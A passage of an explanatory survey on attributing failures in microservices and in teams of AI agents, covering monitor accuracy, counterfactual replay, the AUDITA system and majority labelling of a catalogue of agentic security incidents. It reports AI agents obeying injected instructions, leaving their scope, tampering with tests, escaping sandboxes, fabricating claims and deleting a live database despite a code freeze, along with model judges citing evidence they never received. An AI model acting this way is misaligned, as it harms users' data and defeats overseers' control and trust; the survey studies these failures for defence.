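However, the new design is not clearly better than the old one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it named the right service first in 61% of cases on AIOps 2022, compared with 74% for the 2025 version. With the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus, it reached 65% on AIOps 2022, 82% on Train-Ticket and 57% on a third collection, RCAEval. Methods without language models were sometimes more accurate on particular systems. Nezha was right 87% of the time on Train-Ticket, but only 6% on AIOps 2022 and never on RCAEval. BARO had the true cause among its first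 three choices in 92% of the RCAEval cases, compared with 80% for RCLAgent with Qwen, and took a fraction of a second.

### The right service for the wrong reason

These scores count an answer as a success if it names the right service, even if the explanation is wrong. In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, the model correctly named the cart service but blamed a network failure, when the service had crashed. It also cited errors in a trace it had never received. An engineer who trusted the explanation would have checked the network first.

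mABC was scored on the fault's path as well as its source. It got 48.2 and 39.3 for paths, about six points less than for causes, although the path score also penalizes mistakes more heavily. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) goes further and examines the models' reasoning. One of its checks is mechanical: the path that a model describes from cause to symptom has to follow connections that exist in a graph of the system. A language model then looks for other defects, such as causal claims without support, events in the wrong order and contradictions. The mechanical check is cheap and any operator with a dependency graph could adopt it. It can't confirm an explanation, though, because a connection may exist without the fault having travelled along it.

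*DataTrace* (2026), which concerns faulty data rather than faulty services, describes two evaluations that found correct answers with poor support. OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of software failures, labels each step of the true causal path, and a large share of correct identifications were not properly grounded in the evidence. AgentLens examined agents that repair software and found that, depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests came from a chaotic or unverified process. Ranking the models by pass rate gave a different order from ranking them by process quality.

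Even the named cause is often wrong on harder data. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the best earlier results on the original OpenRCA were 40% for a bank, 34% for a market and 47% for a telecom system. Those results came from DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, so current models may do better. But the paper also cites a 2026 study of five models in which the most common kinds of mistake persisted in the stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them.

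### Faults that explain every alarm

An older theory offers a way to test an attribution without relying on a model's account of its reasoning. In 1987 Raymond Reiter published a general theory of diagnosis, and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published a method for diagnosing several faults at once. Both start from sets of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. In an outage, each alarm means that at least one component in a certain set is faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal hitting set, which means that it includes at least one component from every alarm's set and that removing any of its components would leave some alarm unexplained.

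In the shop, let A be the cart, B the catalogue with its network connection, C search and D recommendations. A failed cart request passed through the cart and the catalogue, so the first alarm gives the set {A, B}. The other two give {B, C} and {B, D}. B is in all three sets, so {B} is a diagnosis. If B is working, A, C and D must all be faulty, so the only other minimal diagnosis is {A, C, D}.

Suppose each component fails independently with probability 0.01. The probability that only B has failed, and the probability that exactly A, C and D have, are

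P(B) = 0.01 × 0.99³

P(A, C, D) = 0.01³ × 0.99

The first is 0.99² / 0.01² = 9,801 times as large as the second. The catalogue is almost certainly at fault, even though no monitor named it. The investigator could infer this from the alarms by asking which components could have caused each one. De Kleer and Williams also used such probabilities to choose the next measurement. Here, a few test requests to the catalogue over the same connection would be enough.

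Now suppose there are only two alarms, with the sets {A, B} and {C, D}. No component is in both, so no single fault can explain them. The four minimal diagnoses are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}, each with two faults. Even if every monitor votes for A, the second alarm is unexplained. A system that always returns one cause can't give a complete answer here. RCLAgent assumes that each failure has a single root cause, while mABC can name up to four.

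An investigator can therefore check any joint attribution by asking, for every alarm, which of the named causes could have produced it. If none could, the investigator must either add a cause or reject the alarm and give a reason. In the case of the deleted files, suppose one monitor found a suspicious document and another found an error in the tool. An investigator who attributed the deletion to injection alone would have to explain how the injection caused the tool error, or why the error was irrelevant.

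Sun and colleagues publish an example of TrioXpert's output that shows why the check is useful. The Incident Expert attributes most of the trouble to a checkout service, but it labels a slow front-end instance an "independent performance bottleneck" and lists two machines with unusual metrics that may have secondary problems. The explanation therefore gives one symptom a separate cause and leaves two others without a definite cause, even though it reads like an account of a single fault. An engineer could investigate those three next.

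### Missing connections and false alarms

Some alarms are false, so requiring a fault to explain every alarm would produce diagnoses of faults that don't exist. The operator can compare probabilities to decide when it is reasonable to reject an alarm. If each of the earlier alarms, {A, B} and {C, D}, has a probability f of going off when nothing in its set is broken, then one fault and one false alarm are 99f times as likely as two faults. Two faults are therefore about ten times as likely when f is 0.1%, while one fault and one false alarm are about five times as likely when f is 5%. The operator needs each alarm's false-alarm rate from real use, because rates from a simulation can be far too low, as Klymenko's water-circulation test showed.

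Dependency graphs are also incomplete. Suppose all four services use a login service, E, that nobody has put on the graph. The correct sets are then {A, B, E} and {C, D, E}, and a fault in E explains both alarms. An investigator using this graph would conclude that two services had failed at once. When an attribution requires two unrelated failures at the same moment, it is worth looking for a missing connection before accepting it.

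Language models have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty service leaves no spans, RCLAgent may stop at a visible symptom or blame a neighbouring service that does have records. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) points out that a model choosing from a list of candidates can't find a cause that is missing from the list. A model that only has to name the most likely candidate will always produce an answer, but the alarm check can at least show that the answer doesn't fit.

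The figure of 9,801 also depends on components failing independently. If A, C and D run on the same machine, and the machine fails with probability 0.01, its failure alone explains all three alarms and is as likely as a fault in the catalogue. The memory-based system drew on Zhang and colleagues' interviews with 22 developers and reliability engineers, who look for such shared causes by checking which machine hosts each suspect component and comparing alarms from the same period. A dependency graph should therefore include machines and network links as well as services.

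In a system with hundreds of components, the number of minimal diagnoses can be too large to list. Investigators can look for single faults first, then pairs, and stop when the remaining explanations are too improbable to matter. After the repair, they can run the check again. If the recommendation service still times out when the catalogue's connection is working, the catalogue was not the whole cause.

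## Failures in teams of AI agents: one culprit or several causes

AI agents in a team pass results to one another, as microservices do, so one agent's mistake can show up in another's work. One agent may plan the task, several may solve parts of it, and another may check their answers. If the team fails, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it are both possible causes.

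*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which a team failed to answer a question. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and run to up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The labelling took 84 hours. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

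### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to find the culprits in three ways. A whole-log judge reads the entire log and names an agent and a step. A step-by-step judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. A halving judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

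The same model can identify different steps as the cause of a failure depending on how it processes the log. Suppose an agent opens the wrong web page at step 2 and corrects itself at step 3. At step 5 a solver misreads a date, at step 8 a verifier approves it, and at step 10 the team gives the wrong answer. A step-by-step judge may stop at step 2, because it hasn't yet processed the correction. A whole-log judge may choose step 10, where the failure is obvious. If a judge that repeatedly halves the log rates the verifier's approval as the worst mistake, it keeps steps 6 to 10 and can never return to step 5.

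The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged over both kinds of log, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, though people often quote them together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole log to compare the agents but has trouble finding one detail in so much text.

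They also combined the two methods by having the whole-log judge name an agent and the step-by-step judge search only that agent's steps. On the hand-built team's 58 logs, this found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step judge alone. That is about seven correct steps instead of four or five. The combination also used almost nine times as much text as the whole-log judge. Still, it is a sensible way to combine monitors because it uses each judge for the task it does better.

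The best methods of 2026 do much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread from step to step and look separately for agents stuck in a loop. A model then considers up to four suspects and judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. This method found the right agent 74.1% of the time and the right step 32.8% of the time on the hand-built team's logs, and 66.7% and 50.0% of the time on the other logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps over both kinds of log. In Liao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o outperformed three newer open-weight models, so newer models did not account for the improvement. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model to attribute failures, and it reached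 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps on another benchmark, TracerTraj.

Scores from trained systems can be misleading when researchers have planted the errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a successor to Who&When that contains planted errors. A word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two systems, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs from one of them. The classifier couldn't have checked a step against the rest of the run, so it must have recognized traces that the planting had left in the text. On a benchmark that also included natural failures, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Operators have to explain natural failures, so they should test a monitor on those.

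### A mistake and a missed check

Under counterfactual attribution, an action is a cause of a failure if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have avoided the failure.

Suppose a solver adds up some costs and gets 84 when the total is 94, and a verifier approves the answer. If the solver had written 94, the verifier would have approved it and the team would have succeeded. If the verifier had rejected 84, the solver would have tried again and, we assume, got it right. Correcting either action would have prevented the failure, so a monitor that names the solver as a cause and one that names the verifier are both right, and the operator has two things to repair.

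The usual combination rules handle this case badly. A vote discards one of the causes. An average gives each a probability of 0.5, which looks like doubt about which agent was responsible, although both certainly were. These problems arise because the operator asks each monitor for one culprit. The operator could instead ask every monitor whether correcting each suspect action would have avoided the failure. The probabilities for different actions then don't have to sum to one. Here a single failure has two causes, unlike the outages in which investigators needed several faults to explain all the alarms.

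The answer also depends on what counts as a correction. The agent that writes the final answer could always have avoided the failure by writing the right one, so without a limit on corrections it would be a cause in every log. A fair correction is something the agent could have done with the information it had. The definition in Zhang and colleagues is loose in another way, because it also corrects the later actions. An early mistake can then pass the test even if a later, unrelated one would have ruined the task anyway. The experts also did not rerun the teams, so they had to imagine the corrected runs.

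When several actions pass, a benchmark with one label per log needs a way to choose. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest, so they would blame the solver. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the verifier if its job was to check the answer, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. The same verdict could therefore earn a monitor full marks on one benchmark and zero on the other. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a third convention, used in the LongRCA benchmark. When one agent instructs another, the label goes to the agent that gave the instruction if the instruction already contained the decisive error, and to the recipient if it departed from a sound instruction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) rejects simply taking the earliest suspect, on the grounds that order in time does not determine responsibility.

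Human experts disagree widely about which steps contributed to a failure when they don't have to settle on one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought contributed to the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% were marked by only one. Some of these disagreements may come from oversights or errors, but others reflect real differences about what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web first or write code.

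In and colleagues keep the disagreement among experts and rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They had language models rank steps the same way and scored the results against the experts' rankings, with 1 as a perfect match. On the hand-built team's logs, three runs of the best single model scored 0.44, and one run each of GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50. Random rankings scored 0.13. Both panels had three votes, so the gain came from mixing models, as it did in Apollo Research's test of severity ratings. However, the ranking measures how many readers suspect a step, not how much the step mattered.

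Allowing several causes can lead to naming too many. On a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every log scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Each cause in a joint attribution therefore has to pass the counterfactual test on its own. The instructions to the judge in *VerifyMAS* (2026) are a good model. They allow several culprits but exclude an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action also contributed.

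### AUDITA: signed messages and declared duties

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built a system that looks for several causes from the start. Every message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of its intended effect. A sealed record preserves the messages, so nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed. The operator also declares each agent's duties in advance. For example, a solver's answer must match its working, and an aggregator must combine the solvers' answers by a stated rule.

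After a failure, AUDITA works in four steps:

1. Set aside any message whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. Search for the smallest sets of actions whose correction would have avoided the failure. An action that an agent had a duty to take, but didn't, counts as well.
3. Rerun the system with each correction, and keep only the causes that pass.
4. Check each agent's conduct against its duties.

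The result separates two questions that a single label merges, namely whether an agent caused the failure and whether it broke a duty. An agent can do either without the other. AUDITA also grades each cause:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is the set of corrected actions and W is the set of other events that the test must hold fixed. An agent receives the highest grade of any set that includes one of its actions. In the cost example, correcting either agent is enough, so the solver and the verifier both get a grade of 1. The grades measure how responsible each agent was, not its share of the blame, so they needn't add up to 1.

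Du and Chen tested the system on a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier, all running on a 2024 model. Du and Chen produced three sets of 480 cases, planted faults in them, and checked every label by rerunning the team. A solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 56 of 57 failures in one set, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the third, although Du and Chen had expected joint causes to be rare. A solver's wrong answer usually did harm only because the aggregator also failed to do its job.

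The table shows how far each method's grades were from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect result.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Correcting one step at a time | 0.408 |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide responsibility among all the agents | 0.223 |
| AUDITA with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| AUDITA without the correct answers | 0.159 |

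The comparison favours AUDITA because the true grades depend on the same declared duties that AUDITA uses, and because the model judge could name only one culprit when nearly all cases had two. Without the duties, AUDITA did no better than correcting one step at a time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that single labels lose information, but weaker evidence that AUDITA interprets a log better than a language model does. On Who&When, whose logs contain no signatures and can't be rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%. The same language model, used as a judge in the three original ways, scored 41% to 51% for the agent and 26% to 34% for the step.

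Du and Chen also looked for missed checks in Who&When. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. The silence was not necessarily a cause of the failure in all of these logs. The logs contain no declared duties, so Du and Chen identified these agents by their role names, and nobody tested whether an objection would have saved the task. The figure is better read as the share of logs in which a second cause is worth looking for.

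### What the duties and the record assume

Omissions can count as causes only if there is a list of duties. Without one, every agent that saw the wrong total would be a suspect, because any of them could have objected. But much of the verdict then depends on the list. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each case the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was at fault changed in 69.8% of cases, while the agents' causal grades stayed the same. An operator who writes the duties after an incident could clear almost any component, so the list has to be written beforehand and reported with the verdict.

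*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar point about hindsight. A verifier shouldn't be blamed for missing an outdated interface if nobody asked it to check for one, even if it could have noticed. When fault depends on duties, some failures are also nobody's fault. If a solver reasons consistently, follows every rule and still gets the wrong answer, AUDITA reports it as a cause that broke no duty. Du and Chen prove that, as long as honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

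A method that must return a culprit will blame someone even when no one is at fault. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, language-model judges named someone every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer, while AUDITA named no one. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a monitor's accusation alone.

The signatures matter when someone has a reason to falsify the record. In tests with forged messages, AUDITA's verdict did not change, but the same analysis of an unsigned copy of the record blamed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. A signature shows who wrote a message, not whether it is true. The record also has to be complete. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to a channel that the system did not record, AUDITA missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no innocent agents.

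### Rerunning the failure

An investigator can use replay to test any joint attribution against the counterfactual definition, whatever rule produced the attribution. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the blamed step, replaces that step with a correct one, and lets the agents continue. If the failure disappears, the step was a cause; if it remains, the attribution is wrong or incomplete.

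For the deleted files, investigators would work on a copy of the customer's account. They could remove the suspicious instruction, repair the tool, or do both. Two patterns are especially informative:

| Change before the rerun | Instruction acted through the faulty tool | Either fault was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | Files survive | Files lost |
| Repair the tool | Files survive | Files lost |
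| Do both | Files survive | Files survive |
| Grade of each cause | 1 | ½ |

The first pattern provides the missing evidence for "both", which until then was only a convenient way to reconcile two contradictory monitors. The second shows why correcting one fault at a time can mislead. If either fault would have deleted the files by itself, they still disappear when only one is corrected, and an investigator who tested the faults separately would conclude that neither was a cause. On simulated accidents of this kind, the method that corrects one step at a time had an error of 1.0, while AUDITA, which also tests combinations, had an error of 0. If the files disappear even after both corrections, the investigator has to consider the model's own choice or a cause that isn't on the list.

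The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of suspects. Fourteen suspects allow 14 single corrections, 91 pairs and 16,383 combinations in all. In a simulated factory, each added suspect roughly doubled AUDITA's computing time, from 0.9 seconds for 8 suspects to 62 seconds for 14. With real agents, every rerun also means paying for new model calls. To limit reruns, it is reasonable to test single corrections first, then pairs among the strongest suspects, though this can miss a cause that needs three corrections at once.

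Randomness is a bigger obstacle, because language models often give different answers to the same input, so a rerun can succeed by luck. If the unchanged system fails in 60% of reruns, one success after a correction proves very little, because it would have happened 40% of the time anyway. Exact replay requires the same model weights, random seeds and tool versions. Even then, Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time, because processing several together changes the rounding in the calculations. Operators who use a company's hosted model usually can't meet these conditions.

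They can instead rerun both versions many times and compare how often each fails. With n reruns of each version, AUDITA accepts a cause only if the observed failure rate drops by at least

δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where δ is the smallest drop that the operator cares about and α is the accepted risk of a false finding. At a risk of 5%, the second term is 66 percentage points for 20 reruns and 30 points for 100. This bound is very cautious, and ordinary statistical tests would need fewer reruns, but a handful is rarely enough for a cause that only makes failure somewhat more likely.

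In Liao and colleagues' counterfactual step, a language model predicts what would have happened, without a rerun. This takes fewer resources than a rerun and helps narrow the list of suspects. But the prediction is also a monitor's verdict, so it can share the errors of the monitors it is supposed to check.

### Fuller records of what the agents saw

An investigator can replay a step only if the record includes what the agent received, but Who&When's logs contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of those logs contain too little information to attribute the failure reliably. If an agent searched for the wrong person, the mistake might be its own or come from an instruction that the log omits.

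Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results, along with working copies of the systems. A model that could search these full records found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to about 54% and 17%. The fuller records raised accuracy on steps by about three quarters without any rule for combining verdicts, a larger gain than most of the voting schemes in earlier tests achieved.

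Letting the model rerun the systems raised the scores only a little further, to 66.7% and 33.3%. A rerun can only test causes the model has already considered. The benchmark may also understate the benefit because it accepts only one cause per failure, so a step that a rerun confirms as a cause still counts as wrong if the experts chose another.

### Ranking suspects and deciding responsibility

Jarmak argues that automated attribution should rank suspects, and that a named person should make the final finding whenever it will change a repair, an evaluation result or someone's responsibility. Agreement among several automated readers can raise a case's priority but does not settle it, because the readers may not be independent. Her argument relies partly on the 2025 scores, which are now out of date. It still holds for identifying the step where a failure occurred, because the best methods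 on Who&When pick the wrong step in about half of the logs or more.

Those methods are already useful for ranking. On the hand-built team's logs, the whole-log judge of 2025 was within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time, which is close enough to give an engineer a rough place to start reading. All the original methods also identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across those logs, although they were often wrong about individual logs. An operator can use that result to choose which agent to improve first without trusting any single verdict.

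Frequent disagreement among In and colleagues' experts weakens the case for a human decision. A person who signs the finding is accountable for it but may still be wrong. Each expert also needed about 31 minutes for a log from the hand-built team, so a company with thousands of failures a week can't have people examine them all. Jarmak accepts automated labels for minor failures and reserves human review for consequential ones.

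For those, she recommends recording the first action that went wrong, the change it caused, the later steps that relied on that change, and the alternatives the reviewer considered. The record should also distinguish the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on or detected it. If the evidence fits several explanations equally well, the reviewer should record the finding as "unresolved" and note what observation would have decided between them.

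## Security incidents labelled by several models: root causes decided by majority

Catalogues of AI incidents also hold more cases than people can examine closely. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models label the causes, and a person decided only what the models could not settle. Their system, ROGUE-AI (November 2026), uses these labels to choose which incidents to rebuild offline, then tests whether the reported cause produces the harm. The catalogue covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

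### Two labellers, an arbiter and a person

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the same guide and the same record of each incident, then independently labelled it on six dimensions: where the agent worked, the root cause, the kind of attacker (if any), the harm, whether reproducing the incident would require training a model, and whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. They disagreed about 134 incidents, more than half of the total. GPT-5.6 Luna arbitrated those, and any value that two of the three models chose became the label.

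Each of the 253 incidents had six labels, making about 1,500 labels. All three models gave different answers for 22 of these, about one in seventy, so there was no majority. In a further pass, a model applied the guide's tie-break rules to those 22 and recorded a reason for each, and then one of the researchers made the final decision. Labelling the incidents and writing up the claims for testing cost about $4 in total.

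Consulting the arbiter only about disputes is efficient, because a third vote can't change the result when two labellers agree. But in a dispute, whichever of the two labels the arbiter picks wins, so a single model effectively decided most of the contested values. Language models also often make the same mistakes, and when both labellers do, no one reviews the label.

### Agreement beyond chance

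Two labellers can agree often simply because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of items on which the labellers agree. E is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A check by Wang and colleagues shows how much correcting for chance agreement matters. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna to relabel the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, without showing it the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in only 55 (76%), yet the kappas were similar, at 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. Based on these kappas, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement on the attacker question, because most of the incidents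 had no attacker, but only about 21% on root causes, which have many possible values.

Between the two original labellers, kappa was 0.88 for the kind of attacker, 0.66 for whether reproduction needs training, and 0.65 for whether the agent's decision caused the harm. The other dimensions, including the root cause, fell between 0.65 and 0.88. The two labels with the lowest agreement helped decide which of the 244 incidents that Wang and colleagues could verify were included in the statistics on causes. Only 199 qualified, so those two labels affect every percentage based on that total.

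One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final attacker and root cause labels in all of them. This is reassuring, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%. A reader may also accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen from a list of eleven.

GPT-5.6 Luna's relabelling is a stricter test in one way, because it was blind. But the same model had been the arbiter, which should have made agreement more likely, and it still chose a different root cause for 17 of the 72 incidents. The finding that 62 of the 72 had no attacker is safe, since a large majority would remain even if all six disputed labels went the other way. The ranking of causes is less secure, since "wrong target" had 23 incidents and "unchecked authority" had 21, and a few changed labels could reverse their order.

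### How the guide chooses a cause

The guide defines eleven root causes. The pool of 199 incidents excludes those with the last two causes in the table, because in those cases the agent made no harmful decision of its own.

| Root cause | Why the agent's action did harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It obeyed text from a web page, email or similar source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or had someone confirm | 27 |
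| Goal overreach | It left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated falsehoods that someone relied on | 6 |
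| Failure escalation | Its recovery from an error grew into the harm | 2 |
| Manipulation | A person or agent talked it into the action | 1 |
| Platform flaw | The vendor's own infrastructure failed | excluded |
| Malicious operation | It did what its malicious owner wanted | excluded |

Several causes often fit the same incident, so the guide has rules for choosing one. If two fit, the labeller picks the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong database after a vague request, the labeller picks "wrong target", even if the vague request was also to blame. "Unchecked authority" applies only when no other cause does.

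These rules are sensible, but they settle disputes by convention. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when the customer had forbidden any changes. The agent broke a rule, its development work shared a database with the live site, and it had the credentials to delete live data without asking. The guide uses breaking a code freeze as its example of "instruction disregard", but when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, they tested the effect of the shared database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is good evidence that the shared database was a cause. But removing the credentials would presumably have saved the records too, so the experiment can't show which cause should be called the root cause.

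A different labelling guide would produce different statistics. If its first question were whether a confirmation step would have stopped the agent, many "wrong target" incidents would move to "unchecked authority", and that category could account for as many as 44 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm instead of 21. The choice of guide makes little difference to the remedy in this case, because Wang and colleagues recommend limiting agents' permissions for both causes.

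Which cause is largest also depends on how finely the guide divides them. "Untrusted instruction" ranks first, with 41% of the pool. But in the case of the deleted files, the investigators used one category, "own choice", for everything the agent did without outside interference. Unchecked authority, goal overreach, wrong target, instruction disregard, fabrication and failure escalation would mostly belong there, and together they make up 95 incidents, more than the 82 for untrusted instructions. The guide also has no obvious place for a tool that malfunctions, because "untrusted component" requires malice or an unapproved change. An operator therefore can't learn from the catalogue how common tool faults are.

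The labels are also weak predictors of how often agents will repeat the harm in a similar situation. Root cause explained 18% of the variation in that rate, while differences between individual replications explained 75%. An operator can use the catalogue to decide which kinds of incident to prepare for, but should check that the definitions match before using its percentages as priors for a new case.

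### When three majorities contradict each other

An operator who wants more than a single label could break the cause into smaller questions and have the labellers vote on each. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain why the majority answers can contradict each other even when every voter reasons correctly. In their main example, a court of three judges must find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges find that the contract was valid and two find that the defendant broke it, but only one judge accepts both, so the other two find that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

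The same thing can happen with the deleted files. Suppose the agent had installed a clean-up tool, and three labellers apply the rule that the tool caused the incident if and only if it was malicious and the agent acted on its output. According to labeller A, the tool's publisher planted a harmful recommendation and the agent followed it. According to labeller B, the tool was malicious, but the agent had ordered the deletion before the tool replied. According to labeller C, the agent acted on the output, but the tool was not malicious and the agent misread an accurate list.

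| Labeller | The tool was malicious | The agent acted on its output | The tool caused the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each majority verdict is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that the tool was malicious and the agent acted on its output, yet the tool did not cause the incident. This contradicts the rule that all three labellers accept.

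The contradiction comes from turning each vote into a yes or a no. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) treats the share of votes for a statement as a degree of collective belief. The shares here are two thirds, two thirds and one third, which are consistent as probabilities. A linear pool would give the same figures. But the operator still has to decide whether to treat the tool as the cause.

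No voting rule removes the problem entirely. List and Pettit prove that a rule can't guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of answers if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions and treats all voters equally and all statements the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a related result that also covers questions with many possible answers, such as estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the median estimates of the first two gives €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

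Their result applies when at least three questions are linked in a way that no two of them are. If only two questions are linked, the majorities on them share at least one voter, so they can't contradict each other if that voter is consistent. Most of the links in ROGUE-AI's guide seem to be between two questions. For example, a malicious component implies that someone supplied it, and a platform flaw implies that the agent made no harmful decision. The dilemma is therefore less likely to arise with its labels than with a detailed questionnaire about each incident.

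### Premises, conclusion or one whole account

One remedy is to vote only on the premises, that the tool was malicious and that the agent acted on its output, and then draw the conclusion from the results. Under this method, the tool is the root cause. Another is to vote only on the conclusion, in which case the majority finds that the tool was not the root cause. The third is to adopt one labeller's whole account, which is consistent if the labeller is, but the answer then depends on which labeller the operator chooses.

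The rules also differ in accuracy. Suppose each labeller is right about each premise 80% of the time and makes errors independently. The table shows how often each rule then reaches the right conclusion about the tool.

| Rule | Both premises true | Only one premise true |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | 80% | 91% |
| Vote on the conclusion | 70% | 93% |
| Adopt one labeller's account | 64% | 84% |

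Voting on the premises catches more of the cases the tool caused, but also wrongly blames the tool slightly more often. Adopting one labeller's account is the least accurate method, because nothing corrects that labeller's mistakes. These differences would be smaller if the labellers made the same errors.

Voting on the premises also gives investigators more information. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains that voting on the conclusion leaves the premises undecided, whereas voting on the premises can guarantee a complete and consistent result. An operator needs to know whether the tool was malicious, because a malicious tool has to be removed even if it didn't delete these files.

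A majority vote on each premise can still produce a conclusion that nobody accepts. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. The root cause of an outage can be a service that no monitor named, so unanimous disagreement with the conclusion doesn't prove it wrong, but it is a good reason to look at the evidence again.

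It may also be unclear which statements should be the premises. If a backup showed that the files had vanished before the agent installed the tool, the conclusion that the tool didn't cause the loss would be better established than either premise. The investigator should then reason backwards from that conclusion and reject a premise.

Voting on the premises also lets labellers manipulate the result. Labeller B, who thinks the tool didn't cause the incident, could get that result by falsely reporting that the tool was honest. Dietrich and List show that preventing such tactics requires deciding each question only from the votes on that question, which allows the contradiction. Manipulation is a concern for incident catalogues because a model may label incidents that involve its own maker. In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, 53 incidents involve Anthropic's products, 50 OpenAI's and 22 Google's, and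 models from those companies did the labelling. An operator can compare how each model labels incidents involving its maker's products with how it labels those involving other companies' products.

Dietrich and List find that, of the common rules, only three kinds are consistent in general: adopting a fixed voter's account, choosing the most common whole account, and choosing the account closest to all the others. With the three labellers, the last two rules produce a tie, because each account has one supporter and differs from each of the others on exactly two statements. A stricter rule, which accepts a statement only if more than two thirds of the voters do, avoids the contradiction by leaving all three statements undecided.

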